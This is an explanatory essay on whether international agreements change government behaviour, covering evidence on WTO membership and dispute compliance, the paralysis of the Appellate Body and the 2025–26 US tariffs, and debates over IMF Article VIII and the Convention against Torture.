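Davis and Li (*Shining Light on Regulatory Policies*, 2023) studied whether WTO disputes affect countries that are not being sued. WTO members must notify each other of new product standards and food safety rules that affect trade, but a government can easily leave some out because nobody else knows what its ministries are drafting. Davis and Li collected 78,683 notifications by 135 countries from 1995 to 2022. They compared countries that had joined a dispute over such rules as third parties with similar countries that had not, before and after the dispute. Third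 parties to disputes over product standards later submitted 28.5 to 58.8 percent more notifications of such standards.

That is a large change in behaviour for countries facing no penalty, but it is a change in reporting, and a government can report a rule without making it less protectionist. Governments that join disputes may also have been more interested in the WTO before they joined, and matching can only partly correct for this.

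Even if governments obeyed every WTO ruling, the rulings would directly affect only a small part of world trade. Bown and Reynolds (2015) traced nearly three-quarters of the disputes begun between 1995 and 2011 to particular imports. Those imports averaged about $55 billion a year, or roughly 0.5 percent of the world total in 2011. If the WTO has a large effect on trade, most of it must come from governments following the rules without being sued.

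### Whether members trade more

Rose (2003), in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, asked whether countries that belong to the system trade more than countries outside it. The executive summary consists of one word, "No." The paper, which appeared in shorter form in 2004, covers 175 countries over more than fifty years and uses a gravity model, so called because trade between two countries increases with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. A simple version is

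log(trade) = a + b × log(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − c × log(distance) + γ × (1 if both are members, otherwise 0)

Here γ measures the effect of membership. For example, a value of 0.21 means that members trade about 23 percent more than the model would otherwise predict, because e^0.21 is about 1.23. Rose found little evidence that members' trade differed from outsiders' trade.

Subramanian and Wei replied in 2007 that this average combined very different effects. They found that membership strongly increased the trade of industrial countries but not of developing ones. It also increased trade in lightly protected sectors but not in agriculture or textiles, and for countries that joined the WTO but not for older developing members of the GATT. This pattern broadly matches what the rules required. Rich countries had cut their tariffs in successive GATT rounds, while many former colonies had joined on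 terms inherited from their rulers. An effect that appears mainly where a treaty required real changes is better evidence of constraint than a high average would be.

Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz thought Rose had misclassified many countries. The GATT gave rights and duties to most colonies of its members, and to newly independent states that went on applying its rules while they decided whether to join. It also covered countries that were still negotiating entry, such as Japan, which took part from 1953 but became a full member only in 1955. Rose counted all of these as outsiders, so he was partly comparing members with countries that received the same treatment. Goldstein and her co-authors reproduced his null result when they counted only formal members. When they included all participants with these rights and duties, they found that the GATT and WTO had substantially increased trade, including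 for the informal participants.

Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero (2019), in *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, used more than 50,000 statistical controls for every exporter and importer in each year and for every pair of countries. The positive effect disappeared, even when they included informal participants. But their method gives the most weight to the largest trade flows. When they used shares of trade instead, they found signs of gains for small countries.

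Their data also left out domestic sales, which are what firms sell in their own country. Suppose a country joins the WTO and cuts its tariffs for everyone, and its imports from every partner rise by 40 percent. A control for that importer in that year absorbs the whole increase, because it is the same for all partners, so membership seems to have no effect. If the data include domestic sales, the model can detect the switch from local goods to imports. Larch, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership*, added these sales for 186 countries and found a very large effect.

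Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, pooled the estimates from 71 papers and then made their own estimates, also using data on domestic sales. Their lower figure excludes the worldwide growth in trade relative to domestic sales, while their higher figure includes it because WTO tariff cuts may have caused some of it. Tanaka (2023), in *Estimating the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade*, accounted for countries joining at different times.

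| Estimate | Increase in trade between members |
|---|---|
| Esteve-Pérez and colleagues | none |
| Campos and colleagues, average of earlier estimates | 23% |
| Campos and colleagues, own estimates | 38% to 54% |
| Tanaka, 5 years after both countries joined | 12.5% to 25.7% |
| Tanaka, 10 years after both countries joined | 21.5% to 79.5% |
| Larch and colleagues | 140% |

Membership is probably associated with more trade, and the argument for including domestic sales is good. The size of the effect is still very uncertain, and the two papers that include domestic sales are not fully independent, because Mario Larch and Yoto Yotov worked on both.

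A harder problem is that governments choose when to join. A government that has decided to open its economy may cut tariffs, sell off state firms and apply to the WTO in the same few years. Controls for each pair of countries remove lasting differences between them, but not the effects of reforms made around the time of joining. Larch and colleagues also found that membership raised trade with non-members by 72 percent. The WTO may have required reforms that helped all foreign firms, but the same increase would appear if governments had planned to open up anyway.

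### The gap between the ceiling and the tariff

WTO members usually promise not to raise a tariff above a ceiling, known as the bound tariff. The tariff they actually charge, the applied tariff, may be much lower. Ossa (2026), in *The state of the multilateral trading system*, puts the average ceiling at 48.5 percent in India, 31.3 percent in Brazil and 10 percent in China, with applied rates considerably lower.

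A country with a tariff ceiling of 48 percent might charge only 15 percent, so an imported machine worth $100 costs the buyer $115. If the government doubles the tariff to 30 percent, the machine costs $130, and foreign firms may lose much of their market. But the government has kept its promise, and it could raise the tariff to 48 percent without breaking it. It must still charge all other WTO members the same rate, unless an exception applies.

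How far the ceiling constrains the country depends on the tariff it would have chosen without the treaty:

| Tariff it would choose without the treaty | Tariff it charges if it complies | Reduction due to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | none |
| 30% | 30% | none |
| 80% | 48% | 32 points |

The country complies in all three cases. In the first two the ceiling has no effect on the tariff, but in the third, perhaps during an economic crisis, it prevents a very large increase. A ceiling well above the current tariff therefore acts as insurance for foreign exporters, and its value is hard to see in ordinary years.

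This makes compliance rates for tariffs very hard to interpret. Suppose nine countries have tariff ceilings of 48 percent and charge 15 percent, while a tenth has a ceiling of 15 percent and charges exactly that. If all ten double their tariffs to 30 percent, only the tenth, which had promised the most, is in breach. The compliance rate is 90 percent, even though all ten countries raised their tariffs by the same amount.

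Ossa, a former chief economist of the WTO, points out that about 72 percent of world goods trade still takes place at MFN tariffs, despite the American tariff increases of 2025. This is good evidence that most trade still takes place on WTO terms. It doesn't show that the rules are keeping those tariffs down, because a tariff doubled from 15 to 30 percent for all members would still count as an MFN tariff.

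Room below the ceiling can also make a ruling easy to obey. If the country in the example loses a case over an illegal import quota, it can abolish the quota and raise its tariff to 48 percent. It has then complied in full, and the case would count as a success in Reich's figure of about 80 percent, but imports may not rise at all. The United States has unusually low ceilings, so it has less room to do this. That may partly explain why its compliance record is poor and that of developing countries is much better, although it cannot explain cases such as online gambling, where no tariff was at stake.

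## The WTO since its appeals court stopped working

Until December 2019, a government that lost a WTO case could delay the ruling but not stop it from taking effect. Now it can usually block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no judges to hear the appeal.

### How the United States emptied the court

The Dispute Settlement Body appoints the Appellate Body's members by consensus, so a single objection can keep a seat empty. The first Trump administration refused to let the selection of replacements begin. As members' terms ran out, the number remaining fell below the three needed to hear a case. Starshinova (2023), in *Is the MPIA a Solution to the WTO Appellate Body Crisis*, dates the Appellate Body's paralysis to 11 December 2019.

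The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body made law by creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. American officials have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. They also objected to judges who kept hearing cases after their terms had expired. The Appellate Body allowed this under its own working procedures, but the United States argued that only the Dispute Settlement Body could decide who stayed on. *Procedural innovations in the MPIA* reports the American view that the Appellate Body used this power sparingly until 2017 and then for indefinite periods. That complaint is weaker than it sounds, because by then the United States was itself blocking the appointment of successors.

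US administrations of both parties have blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the selection process begin, and the United States again refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Colombia correctly pointed out that the Dispute Settlement Understanding obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise, but the Understanding also lets any one member block the appointments.

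### Appealing into the void

Members never amended the rules to deal with an empty court, so a government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void". The Dispute Settlement Body may not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and without judges the appeal stays pending indefinitely. The ruling therefore has no legal force, so the deadline for compliance never starts and the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

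The best-known example began in 2018, when President Trump put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium under Section 232, an American law that lets the president restrict imports for national security. China, the European Union, Canada, India and several others filed complaints. Mavroidis (2025), in *Tariffs, deals and multilateral ideals*, reports that every panel to rule on the tariffs found them illegal, and that the United States escaped the rulings by appealing to the WTO's appeals court, which could no longer hear cases.

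The European Union and others put counter-tariffs on American goods anyway, without the WTO's permission. President Biden later exempted European steel and aluminium, and in 2023 he extended the exemption for two years. Pressure from trading partners therefore still had some effect without a working court, but it helped fewer countries. President Bush lifted his steel tariffs for everyone after losing the earlier case in 2003, while Biden exempted a partner large enough to bargain for an exemption.

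Losing governments have in effect regained the veto they had under the GATT before 1995. Hudec and colleagues found that governments complied with most GATT rulings despite that veto, so the loss of binding appeals need not mean that governments now ignore panels. A recent dispute between China and Turkey over electric vehicles is a small example. After a panel circulated its report in July 2026, Turkey could have blocked it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. Instead, in November the two governments asked the Dispute Settlement Body for more time to negotiate before it considered the report.

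### The substitute court

In 2020 the European Union and a group of other members set up a replacement for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which allows governments to settle disputes by arbitration. Participants promise that three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten will hear any appeal between them. The arbitrators consider only points of law, as the Appellate Body did, and both sides agree to treat the award as final. The loser therefore cannot block a ruling by appealing to a body that no longer functions, and the winner can still seek permission to retaliate.

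Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 WTO members and 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 include the European Union, each of its 27 member states, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not list the United States, India, South Korea or Turkey as participants. The 60.4 percent probably overstates the arrangement's reach, because both sides of a dispute must belong for the arrangement to apply.

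The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute over frozen fries. Colombia had imposed anti-dumping duties in 2018 on fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and both the panel and the arbitrators found them illegal. Colombia changed the duties, but in October 2025 a compliance panel found that the revised duties also broke the rules. Colombia revoked them in March 2026. The European Commission's *Access to Colombia's frozen fries market restored for EU exporters* (2026) calls this the first dispute to reach full compliance through the MPIA and presents it as proof that the arrangement works.

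It did work, but slowly. The duties lasted more than seven years and affected exports worth about €19.3 million a year. A case this small is weak evidence of what a government would do with more at stake.

A dispute between the European Union and China was a harder test. It concerned patents that manufacturers must use to meet a technical standard, such as those for mobile phones. Chinese courts had been issuing "anti-suit injunctions", which barred the owners of such patents from pursuing their claims in other countries, under threat of heavy fines. The fine was 1 million yuan a day in a case between the American firm InterDigital and the phone maker Xiaomi. The panel agreed that China had a policy of issuing these injunctions but rejected most of the European complaint. In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed key parts of that decision and found that the policy broke the WTO's rules on intellectual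 property, as JD Supra's *EU v China* explains.

China then told the WTO that it had withdrawn the policy, citing a notice its Supreme People's Court issued in September 2025. The policy had never been written down, so its withdrawal is hard to check. The European Commission is still monitoring Chinese courts, according to EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026). China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) is more doubtful, noting that the court has not publicly repudiated such injunctions and that recent Chinese legal materials still set out the test for granting them, sometimes with approval. China has formally complied, but only future patent cases will show whether its courts have changed their practice.

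Even if both losing parties have now complied, the MPIA's record will reflect a selection effect, because its members are governments that volunteered to let arbitrators bind them. The United States, the target of most requests to retaliate, has not joined.

### What the 2025 tariffs broke

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on imports from more than 60 countries and declared the American trade deficit a national emergency. He suspended them within days, after a steep fall in share prices, and offered to negotiate. Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam and others hurried to make deals, most of which left them with tariffs no higher than those he had first announced, though still higher than before. Mavroidis finds that the tariffs and deals broke four duties:

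- **Equal treatment.** The tariffs differed by country, which breaks the MFN rule in GATT Article I. In 2025 Brazilian goods faced a 50 percent tariff and Chinese goods 30 percent.
- **Tariff ceilings.** The new tariffs went above the bound tariffs that the United States had accepted under Article II in the negotiations that created the WTO.
- **Notification.** Mavroidis reads Article X as requiring members to notify the WTO of measures like these. When he wrote, in October 2025, the United States had notified neither the tariffs nor the deals.
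- **Exclusive adjudication.** The United States intends to police the deals itself, by raising tariffs again if a partner falls short, although Article 23.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding reserves trade disputes for the WTO.

The first two breaches are clear from the tariffs themselves. The fourth is more debatable because the deals include promises that go beyond WTO rules, such as Japan's commitment to invest $550 billion in the United States, and WTO panels exist to hear disputes about WTO obligations.

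The United States had lawful ways to seek higher tariffs. It could have asked for a waiver, although an exception to equal treatment would have needed every member's agreement. It could also have renegotiated its tariff ceilings under Article XXVIII. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn argued that the tariffs might save the WTO by prompting such talks. Mavroidis disagrees, because a government that raises a ceiling is expected to offer compensation, usually by lowering other tariffs, and must apply the new rate to all members. The Trump administration did not want to do either. The deals also do not qualify as free trade areas, which are exempt from the equal treatment rule only if the partners remove barriers between them.

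Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, defends the tariffs as a remedy for decades of unfair treatment and dismisses WTO litigation as a "drawn-out dispute settlement process". He argues that the deals are easier to enforce because the United States can quickly raise its tariffs again.

### Who decides what counts as an emergency

The most serious legal defence is the security exception in GATT Article XXI. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". In the steel disputes, American lawyers argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole judgement to the government concerned, so a panel has nothing to review.

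The argument is partly right, because few governments would let trade experts decide what their security requires. But if each government could also decide whether an emergency exists, it could excuse any tariff by declaring one. The first panel to rule on the exception, in 2019, took a middle position. It held that panels must judge for themselves whether there is an emergency, but it accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit because Russia's relations with Ukraine had broken down.

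Mavroidis finds that later panels have recognised emergencies only in war-like situations or extreme ones, such as a break in diplomatic relations. For example, when the United States required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China", a panel rejected its security defence partly because trade between the United States and China showed no sign of breaking down.

On this reading the 2025 tariffs would fail easily, since the United States was negotiating long-term trade deals with the countries it had targeted. Mavroidis adds that the administration let the chip maker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in return for 15 percent of the price, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. A trade deficit is an even weaker basis for claiming one. But the United States, which disputes the panels' reading more strongly than any other government, has kept the steel and Hong Kong rulings from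 binding it by appealing them to an appeals court that no longer functions.

### What stopped the tariffs, and what replaced them

By October 2025 China, Canada and Brazil had filed six complaints at the WTO against the new American tariffs, but American courts ruled on the tariffs first. Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president regulate foreign transactions in an emergency. Opponents argued that the law did not let him tax imports, a power the US Constitution reserves to Congress. Two federal courts ruled against him in 2025, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law did not authorise tariffs.

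The Supreme Court decided the case based on how the Constitution divides power between Congress and the president, so it did not need to rule on whether the tariffs broke WTO rules. Unlike a WTO ruling, the decision also covered past tariffs, so the government had to refund the importers who had paid them. The refunds did not go to foreign exporters, even though they had lost sales.

Other American laws still allowed tariffs. Trump first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to put a 10 percent tariff on imports from all countries (Wiseman 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*). Section 122 limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so they were due to expire on 24 July. The administration planned to replace them under Section 301 of the same act, which permits sanctions against trade practices the United States considers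 unfair. New tariffs of 10 and 12.5 percent took effect on most imports on 24 July, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*.

Brazil's case shows roughly how much difference the Supreme Court made:

| Period | Main additional US tariff on Brazilian goods |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 50% |
| After the ruling, under Section 122 | 10% |
| Late 2026, under Section 301 | 25% and 12.5%, or 37.5% where both apply |

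All three tariffs came with exemptions, so the table compares headline rates, not what the average exporter paid. Still, the ruling sharply reduced the tariff for several months, and the president then restored much of it under another law. Mavroidis had predicted in 2025 that a defeat in court would lead to Section 122 and then to Section 301. Monthly American revenue from import taxes also fell, from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in both March and April 2026, a drop of about 30 percent before counting refunds.

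The WTO's dispute procedure had no comparable effect. Brazil has challenged the Section 301 tariffs, and in November 2026 it asked for a panel. The United States used the one objection it is allowed, so Brazil can still get a panel by insisting at a later meeting. But if Brazil wins, the United States can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a court that no longer works. By using Section 301, the United States also undoes the bargain of 1995, since other countries now have neither binding rulings nor protection from that law.

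The other members could have resisted more. China retaliated with its own tariffs and obtained a truce, but most large trading partners negotiated separately and accepted higher tariffs. European trade officials said openly that their deal had nothing to do with economics. Most governments were unwilling to face the consequences of punishing a breach by a country with a market as large as that of the United States.

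Mavroidis concludes that WTO law does not constrain American trade policy in practice, and the evidence on tariffs since 2025 supports him. But the United States has not withdrawn from the WTO. An American received one of the organisation's senior posts in July 2025, although the United States announced a month later that it would stop paying its contributions. By remaining a member while breaking the rules, it keeps its veto over new judges and still benefits when other members treat its exports equally.

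### Whether everyone else still follows the rules

Most WTO members still seem to follow the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule. Ossa estimates that about 72 percent of world goods trade still takes place on MFN terms, down from about 80 percent before the American tariffs of 2025. The share would have fallen much further if other large economies had copied the United States and begun setting a separate tariff for each partner.

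The 72 percent doesn't measure compliance, though supporters of the WTO sometimes quote it as if it did. Members of a free trade area may lawfully charge each other lower tariffs than they charge everyone else, so the MFN share can fall without any country breaking a rule. Suppose all world trade is lawful, with $80 of every $100 taking place at MFN tariffs and $20 within free trade areas. If a large country then puts illegal, discriminatory tariffs on $8 of its imports, the MFN share falls to 72 percent. It falls by the same amount if two countries instead sign a lawful free trade agreement that covers $8 of trade between them.

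Even so, trade restrictions are spreading. In its November 2026 monitoring report, the WTO (2026) counted 333 new restrictive or similar measures in the first half of the year, more than the 300 in all of 2025. Such measures introduced since 2009 and still in force covered 21.3 percent of world imports by the end of June, the highest share since monitoring began. Smaller economies also contributed to the increase in trade measures, but the G20 group of large economies accounts for more than four-fifths of the restrictions, which cover 29.6 percent of its imports, according to the WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026).

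These totals also include tariff increases that stay below the ceiling, so they don't measure breaches. In the same six months, governments also introduced 466 measures that made trade easier, although much of the increase came from temporary responses to the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. World trade has kept growing, and the WTO now expects the volume of goods traded to rise by 3.9 percent in 2026. It credits much of the recent strength to demand for equipment needed for AI, so the growth is poor evidence that trade rules are working.

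### Attempts to repair the system

WTO members agreed in June 2022 to restore a fully working dispute system by 2024, but they missed the deadline. The informal talks lost their coordinator, the Guatemalan diplomat Marco Molina, when his government reportedly dismissed him in February 2024. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds that governments have moved closer to agreement on only one issue, helping developing countries use the system, and that nobody had reported further movement on any issue between December 2024 and early September 2026.

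Wider talks on reforming the WTO have made little more progress. Ministers discussed reform at a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 without a meaningful result. In October the WTO (2026) described a shift towards more substantive discussions, but members still disagreed on whether to revisit existing rules. A meeting of the General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial conferences, also ended that month without decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

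One proposal is to abolish appeals and make panel reports final. Governments that lose could then no longer block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, but nobody could correct a panel's legal mistakes. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to stay inactive for years and conclude that many proposals to change the appeals process would weaken it. Since members make such decisions by consensus, the United States can block any reform it dislikes, just as it blocks the appointment of judges.

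## Currency and human rights treaties with no penalties

Many treaties carry no risk comparable to the trade retaliation a government may face after losing a WTO dispute. Other states have rarely punished breaches of the United Nations convention against torture or of the currency rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign money. If these treaties change what governments do, something other than punishment by other states must be the cause. Researchers studying them have also made some of the most careful attempts to separate a treaty's effects from governments' reasons for signing it.

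### A promise not to block payments

Article VIII of the IMF's charter forbids governments to restrict current payments without the IMF's approval. Current payments cover trade, interest, travel and similar dealings, but not most investment. For example, a central bank that is short of dollars might make an importer wait six months to buy the dollars he owes a foreign firm for a machine. Governments use such restrictions to save foreign currency in a crisis or to favour some imports over others.

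Countries can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting Article VIII, because a transitional clause with no time limit lets them keep the currency restrictions they had when they joined. About half waited more than 31 years to accept it. A government that accepts Article VIII cannot later revoke that acceptance. Researchers can therefore compare members that are bound by the rule with members that are not, without withdrawals distorting the comparison.

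The IMF may stop lending to a member that breaks the rule, but it has seldom done so. Governments that vote to punish another member may worry that they will be next. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) reports that countries borrowing from the IMF were more likely to impose restrictions, even after accounting for their economic troubles. The IMF tolerated many of these restrictions and sometimes approved them temporarily.

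Compliance varied widely. By 1997, 38 of the members that had accepted Article VIII had never restricted payments while bound by it, though some had only just accepted it. The Dominican Republic had restrictions every year from 1967 to 1997, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan each had them for at least three years. The IMF's *Annual Report on Exchange Arrangements and Exchange Restrictions 2021* counted 173 members bound by Article VIII at the end of 2020, of which 34 kept restrictions or multiple exchange rates. About 80 percent had neither, and the other 20 percent were not all in breach, because the count includes measures that the IMF had approved.

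### What signing seemed to change

From 1967 to 1997, countries bound by Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, while other IMF members did so in 76 percent. The treaty probably did not cause the whole difference of 50 percentage points, since richer and more stable economies were more likely to sign and had less need of restrictions.

Simmons tried to control for such differences. She used yearly records for 133 countries and a logit model to estimate the probability that a government would restrict payments in a given year. The model accounted for trade shocks, the balance of payments, economic growth, currency reserves, IMF loans and the time since the last restriction. She then compared two hypothetical countries that matched on all these factors, only one of which had accepted Article VIII. One year after their last restriction, the estimated chance of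 restricting payments was 87 percent for the country that had not accepted it and 69 percent for the country that had.

The 18-point difference grew to 27 points two years after the last restriction. After five years it was only about 2 points, because by then hardly any country went back to restrictions, whether it had signed or not. So the treaty seemed to matter most when a government had recently opened its currency market and might still bring restrictions back.

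Simmons thinks governments kept the promise to protect their reputation with traders and investors, who can take their business to another country. Article VIII gives traders and investors a clear standard for judging a government, and regular IMF reviews make breaches easier to see. Two of her findings fit this explanation. Signatories were much more likely to break the rule when their neighbours were breaking it, perhaps because investors blamed them less. They were also much more likely to comply if they had a reputation for the rule of law at home to protect. But neighbours often suffer the same economic crises, which could also explain the first finding. Simmons controlled for several economic pressures but could not rule this out.

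She also found that signatories with more competent bureaucracies were more likely to impose restrictions. This is some evidence against the managerial view that states often break treaties because they lack the capacity to comply. Rationing foreign currency takes administrative skill, while complying with Article VIII mostly means leaving payments alone.

### The case that selection explains it

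Simmons's comparison works only if the factors she measured account for why countries sign. A finance minister who believes in open markets might both lift restrictions and accept Article VIII, and her data don't measure ministers' beliefs. Von Stein (2005) raises this as her main objection in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, comparing the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug.

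The timing supports her argument. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting the legal duty. Long before they joined, future signatories already restricted less than countries that never signed.

To deal with the causes she could not measure, von Stein adapted a method developed by the economist James Heckman. In simplified form, it estimates two relationships together:

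tendency to sign = measured factors + u

tendency to restrict = measured factors + e

Here u and e stand for all the factors missing from the data. Suppose two countries look identical in the data, each with an apparent 20 percent chance of signing. If only one signs, it probably has some unmeasured reason to do so, such as the minister's beliefs, and therefore a higher u. If countries with a high u also restrict less than their measured circumstances would predict, then u and e are negatively correlated. An ordinary model's estimate of the treaty's effect would then include the effect of the minister's beliefs. Heckman's method estimates the correlation and corrects for it.

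Von Stein estimated the second relationship separately for signatories and non-signatories. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories, which is strong evidence of selection, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could be due to chance. She then calculated how likely an average non-signatory would be to restrict payments if it behaved like a signatory with the same characteristics. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing reduced the chance of new ones by 13 percentage points. From the second year on, the effect almost disappeared. She concluded that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that the standard method had found, depending on the year.

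In her view, Article VIII is still useful, but mainly as a screen. Countries usually have to remove their restrictions before the IMF encourages them to sign, which keeps out governments unwilling to make the effort. Investors can therefore learn something from a country's signature even if the legal duty has no further effect on its behaviour.

### Comparing countries that looked alike

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government may sign because it means to comply and later find that the promise makes it harder to change course. They also questioned the evidence from timing, since a government that lifts its restrictions because it wants to sign has changed its behaviour in response to the treaty before signing it.

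They then reran von Stein's model with both correlations set to zero, which assumes no selection on unmeasured causes. If selection explained most of the gap between her results and the original ones, the estimated effect should have risen back towards 27 points. It rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year after a restriction and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. Most of the gap came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since the last restriction. This weakens both von Stein's claim about selection and the original study, whose 27-point estimate depended heavily on a technical choice.

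Their own method was matching, which looks for pairs of countries that were as similar as possible until one of them signed. It went as follows:

1. They took 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year, and 1,634 periods in which a country did not sign.
2. For each period they estimated the probability that the country would sign, given its economy, its region and its past behaviour. This probability is called a propensity score. It averaged 43 percent for the countries that signed and 2 percent for the others, so most of the others were useless for comparison.
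3. They paired each signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar score and had restricted payments in the same number of the previous four years. They found partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.
4. They compared how often the two groups restricted payments in the fifth and sixth years.

The score included signs of a government's commitment to open markets, such as membership of the GATT or WTO and openness to foreign investment. In the year of signing, signatories were 17.7 points less likely to restrict payments than their partners. A year later the difference was 24.2 points, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1.

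Matching can't correct for a cause that nobody has measured, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Matching also changed which countries the estimate describes. In one matched sample, about 66 percent of the future signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, so this group contained few of the early reformers that made von Stein suspicious. Countries that reformed late may have lifted their restrictions in order to sign, or signed because they had already decided to lift them, and two countries with identical records up to that point could differ in this respect.

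A later study, *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018), supports part of each side's argument. It still models unmeasured causes but drops the assumption, criticised by Simmons and Hopkins, that these causes follow a bell-shaped distribution. Braumoeller and his co-authors tried 153 combinations of other shapes and kept the one that fitted best. Among countries that had signed, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and the effect lasted about ten years. Signing would have reduced the chance by more among non-signatories, 10.5 points, which Braumoeller and his co-authors treat as evidence of screening.

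Their model also assumes that the number of neighbours that have signed affects a country's restrictions only by making that country more likely to sign. They consider this clearly true, but it is doubtful because Simmons had found that countries tend to copy their neighbours' restrictions.

| Estimate | Fewer restrictions among signatories |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons, two years after the last restriction | 27 points |
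| von Stein, first year without restrictions | 13 points |
| von Stein, later years | almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year after signing | 24.2 points |
| Braumoeller and colleagues, average | 5.9 points |

These estimates cover different countries and years, so they should not be averaged. All are far below 50 points, so most of the raw difference comes from the kind of country that signs. But even the sceptical study found some effect, and a modest effect is more likely than none.

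A change of government offers a different test, because the new leaders did not choose to sign and may dislike the policy. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found that Article VIII constrained governments less after power moved from the right to the left, but still had a significant effect. If governments had complied only because the leaders who signed already favored the policy, the effect should have disappeared when those leaders left office.

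### The Convention against Torture

Foreign firms lose money when a government blocks payments, so they have a reason to react, but few outsiders lose anything when a government tortures its own citizens. The United Nations adopted the Convention against Torture in 1984, and more than 170 states have joined. They must make torture a crime, investigate complaints, allow victims to claim compensation and keep statements obtained by torture out of court. They cannot use war or any other emergency to justify torture. A committee of ten experts reviews governments' reports, but it can only criticise a state that breaks the rules.

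*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) led many scholars to doubt that such treaties work. It covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: torture, genocide, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. For torture, Hathaway turned the US State Department's annual human rights reports into a five-point scale. She then compared countries that had ratified treaties with those that had not, allowing for other influences such as wealth, war and democracy.

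Hathaway found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records. Once she allowed for other influences, however, ratification was often associated with no improvement, and sometimes with worse practices than a country's circumstances would predict. The exception was full democracies, where ratification tended to go with better practices. She suggested that ratifying gives a government an easy way to express support for human rights, which may reduce the pressure on it to change.

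The association does not show that the treaties made matters worse. Selection made a treaty look more effective than it was in the IMF debate, but it may make the torture convention look less effective than it is. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely to join the convention than those with one party or none, and also practised more torture. He argues that where people can organise, some challenge the regime and it tortures them, while the legal parties are strong enough to win small concessions, such as a signature on a treaty. A simple comparison of dictatorships that joined with those that did not would then make the convention look harmful even if it had no effect.

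The political scientist Yonatan Lupu also attributes the odd result to selection, as Washington Monthly reported. He borrowed a technique that scholars of the US Congress use to place legislators on a political scale according to their votes. Applied to states, the technique estimates their underlying preferences, so researchers can compare governments that were about equally inclined to join a treaty. This is a promising way to measure something like the "political will" that von Stein thought unobservable, although a government that joins for show may look the same on this scale as one that intends to comply.

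### Whether stricter reporting hid improvement

Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, challenged scores like Hathaway's, which are based on annual reports by the State Department and Amnesty International. Fariss argued that the people who write these reports have come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Suppose a country had 100 cases of torture in 1985, of which monitors found 20, and 60 cases in 2005, of which they found 45. Torture fell by 40 percent, but reported cases more than doubled.

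This could bias the results against the convention in particular. It took effect in 1987 and gained members gradually, so more countries belonged to it in the years when reporting was stricter. Comparing countries only within the same year would remove the bias if monitors had become equally strict everywhere, but monitors may have found it easier to investigate countries that had opened up.

Fariss combined the annual scores with records of mass killings and executions, which researchers can revise when new evidence appears. His model treated respect for human rights as a hidden quantity behind all these measures. It allowed the level of abuse that led to a bad score to change from year to year, but kept the standard for counting a mass killing fixed. By the resulting measure, human rights had improved in recent decades, and countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture had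 better records than those that had not.

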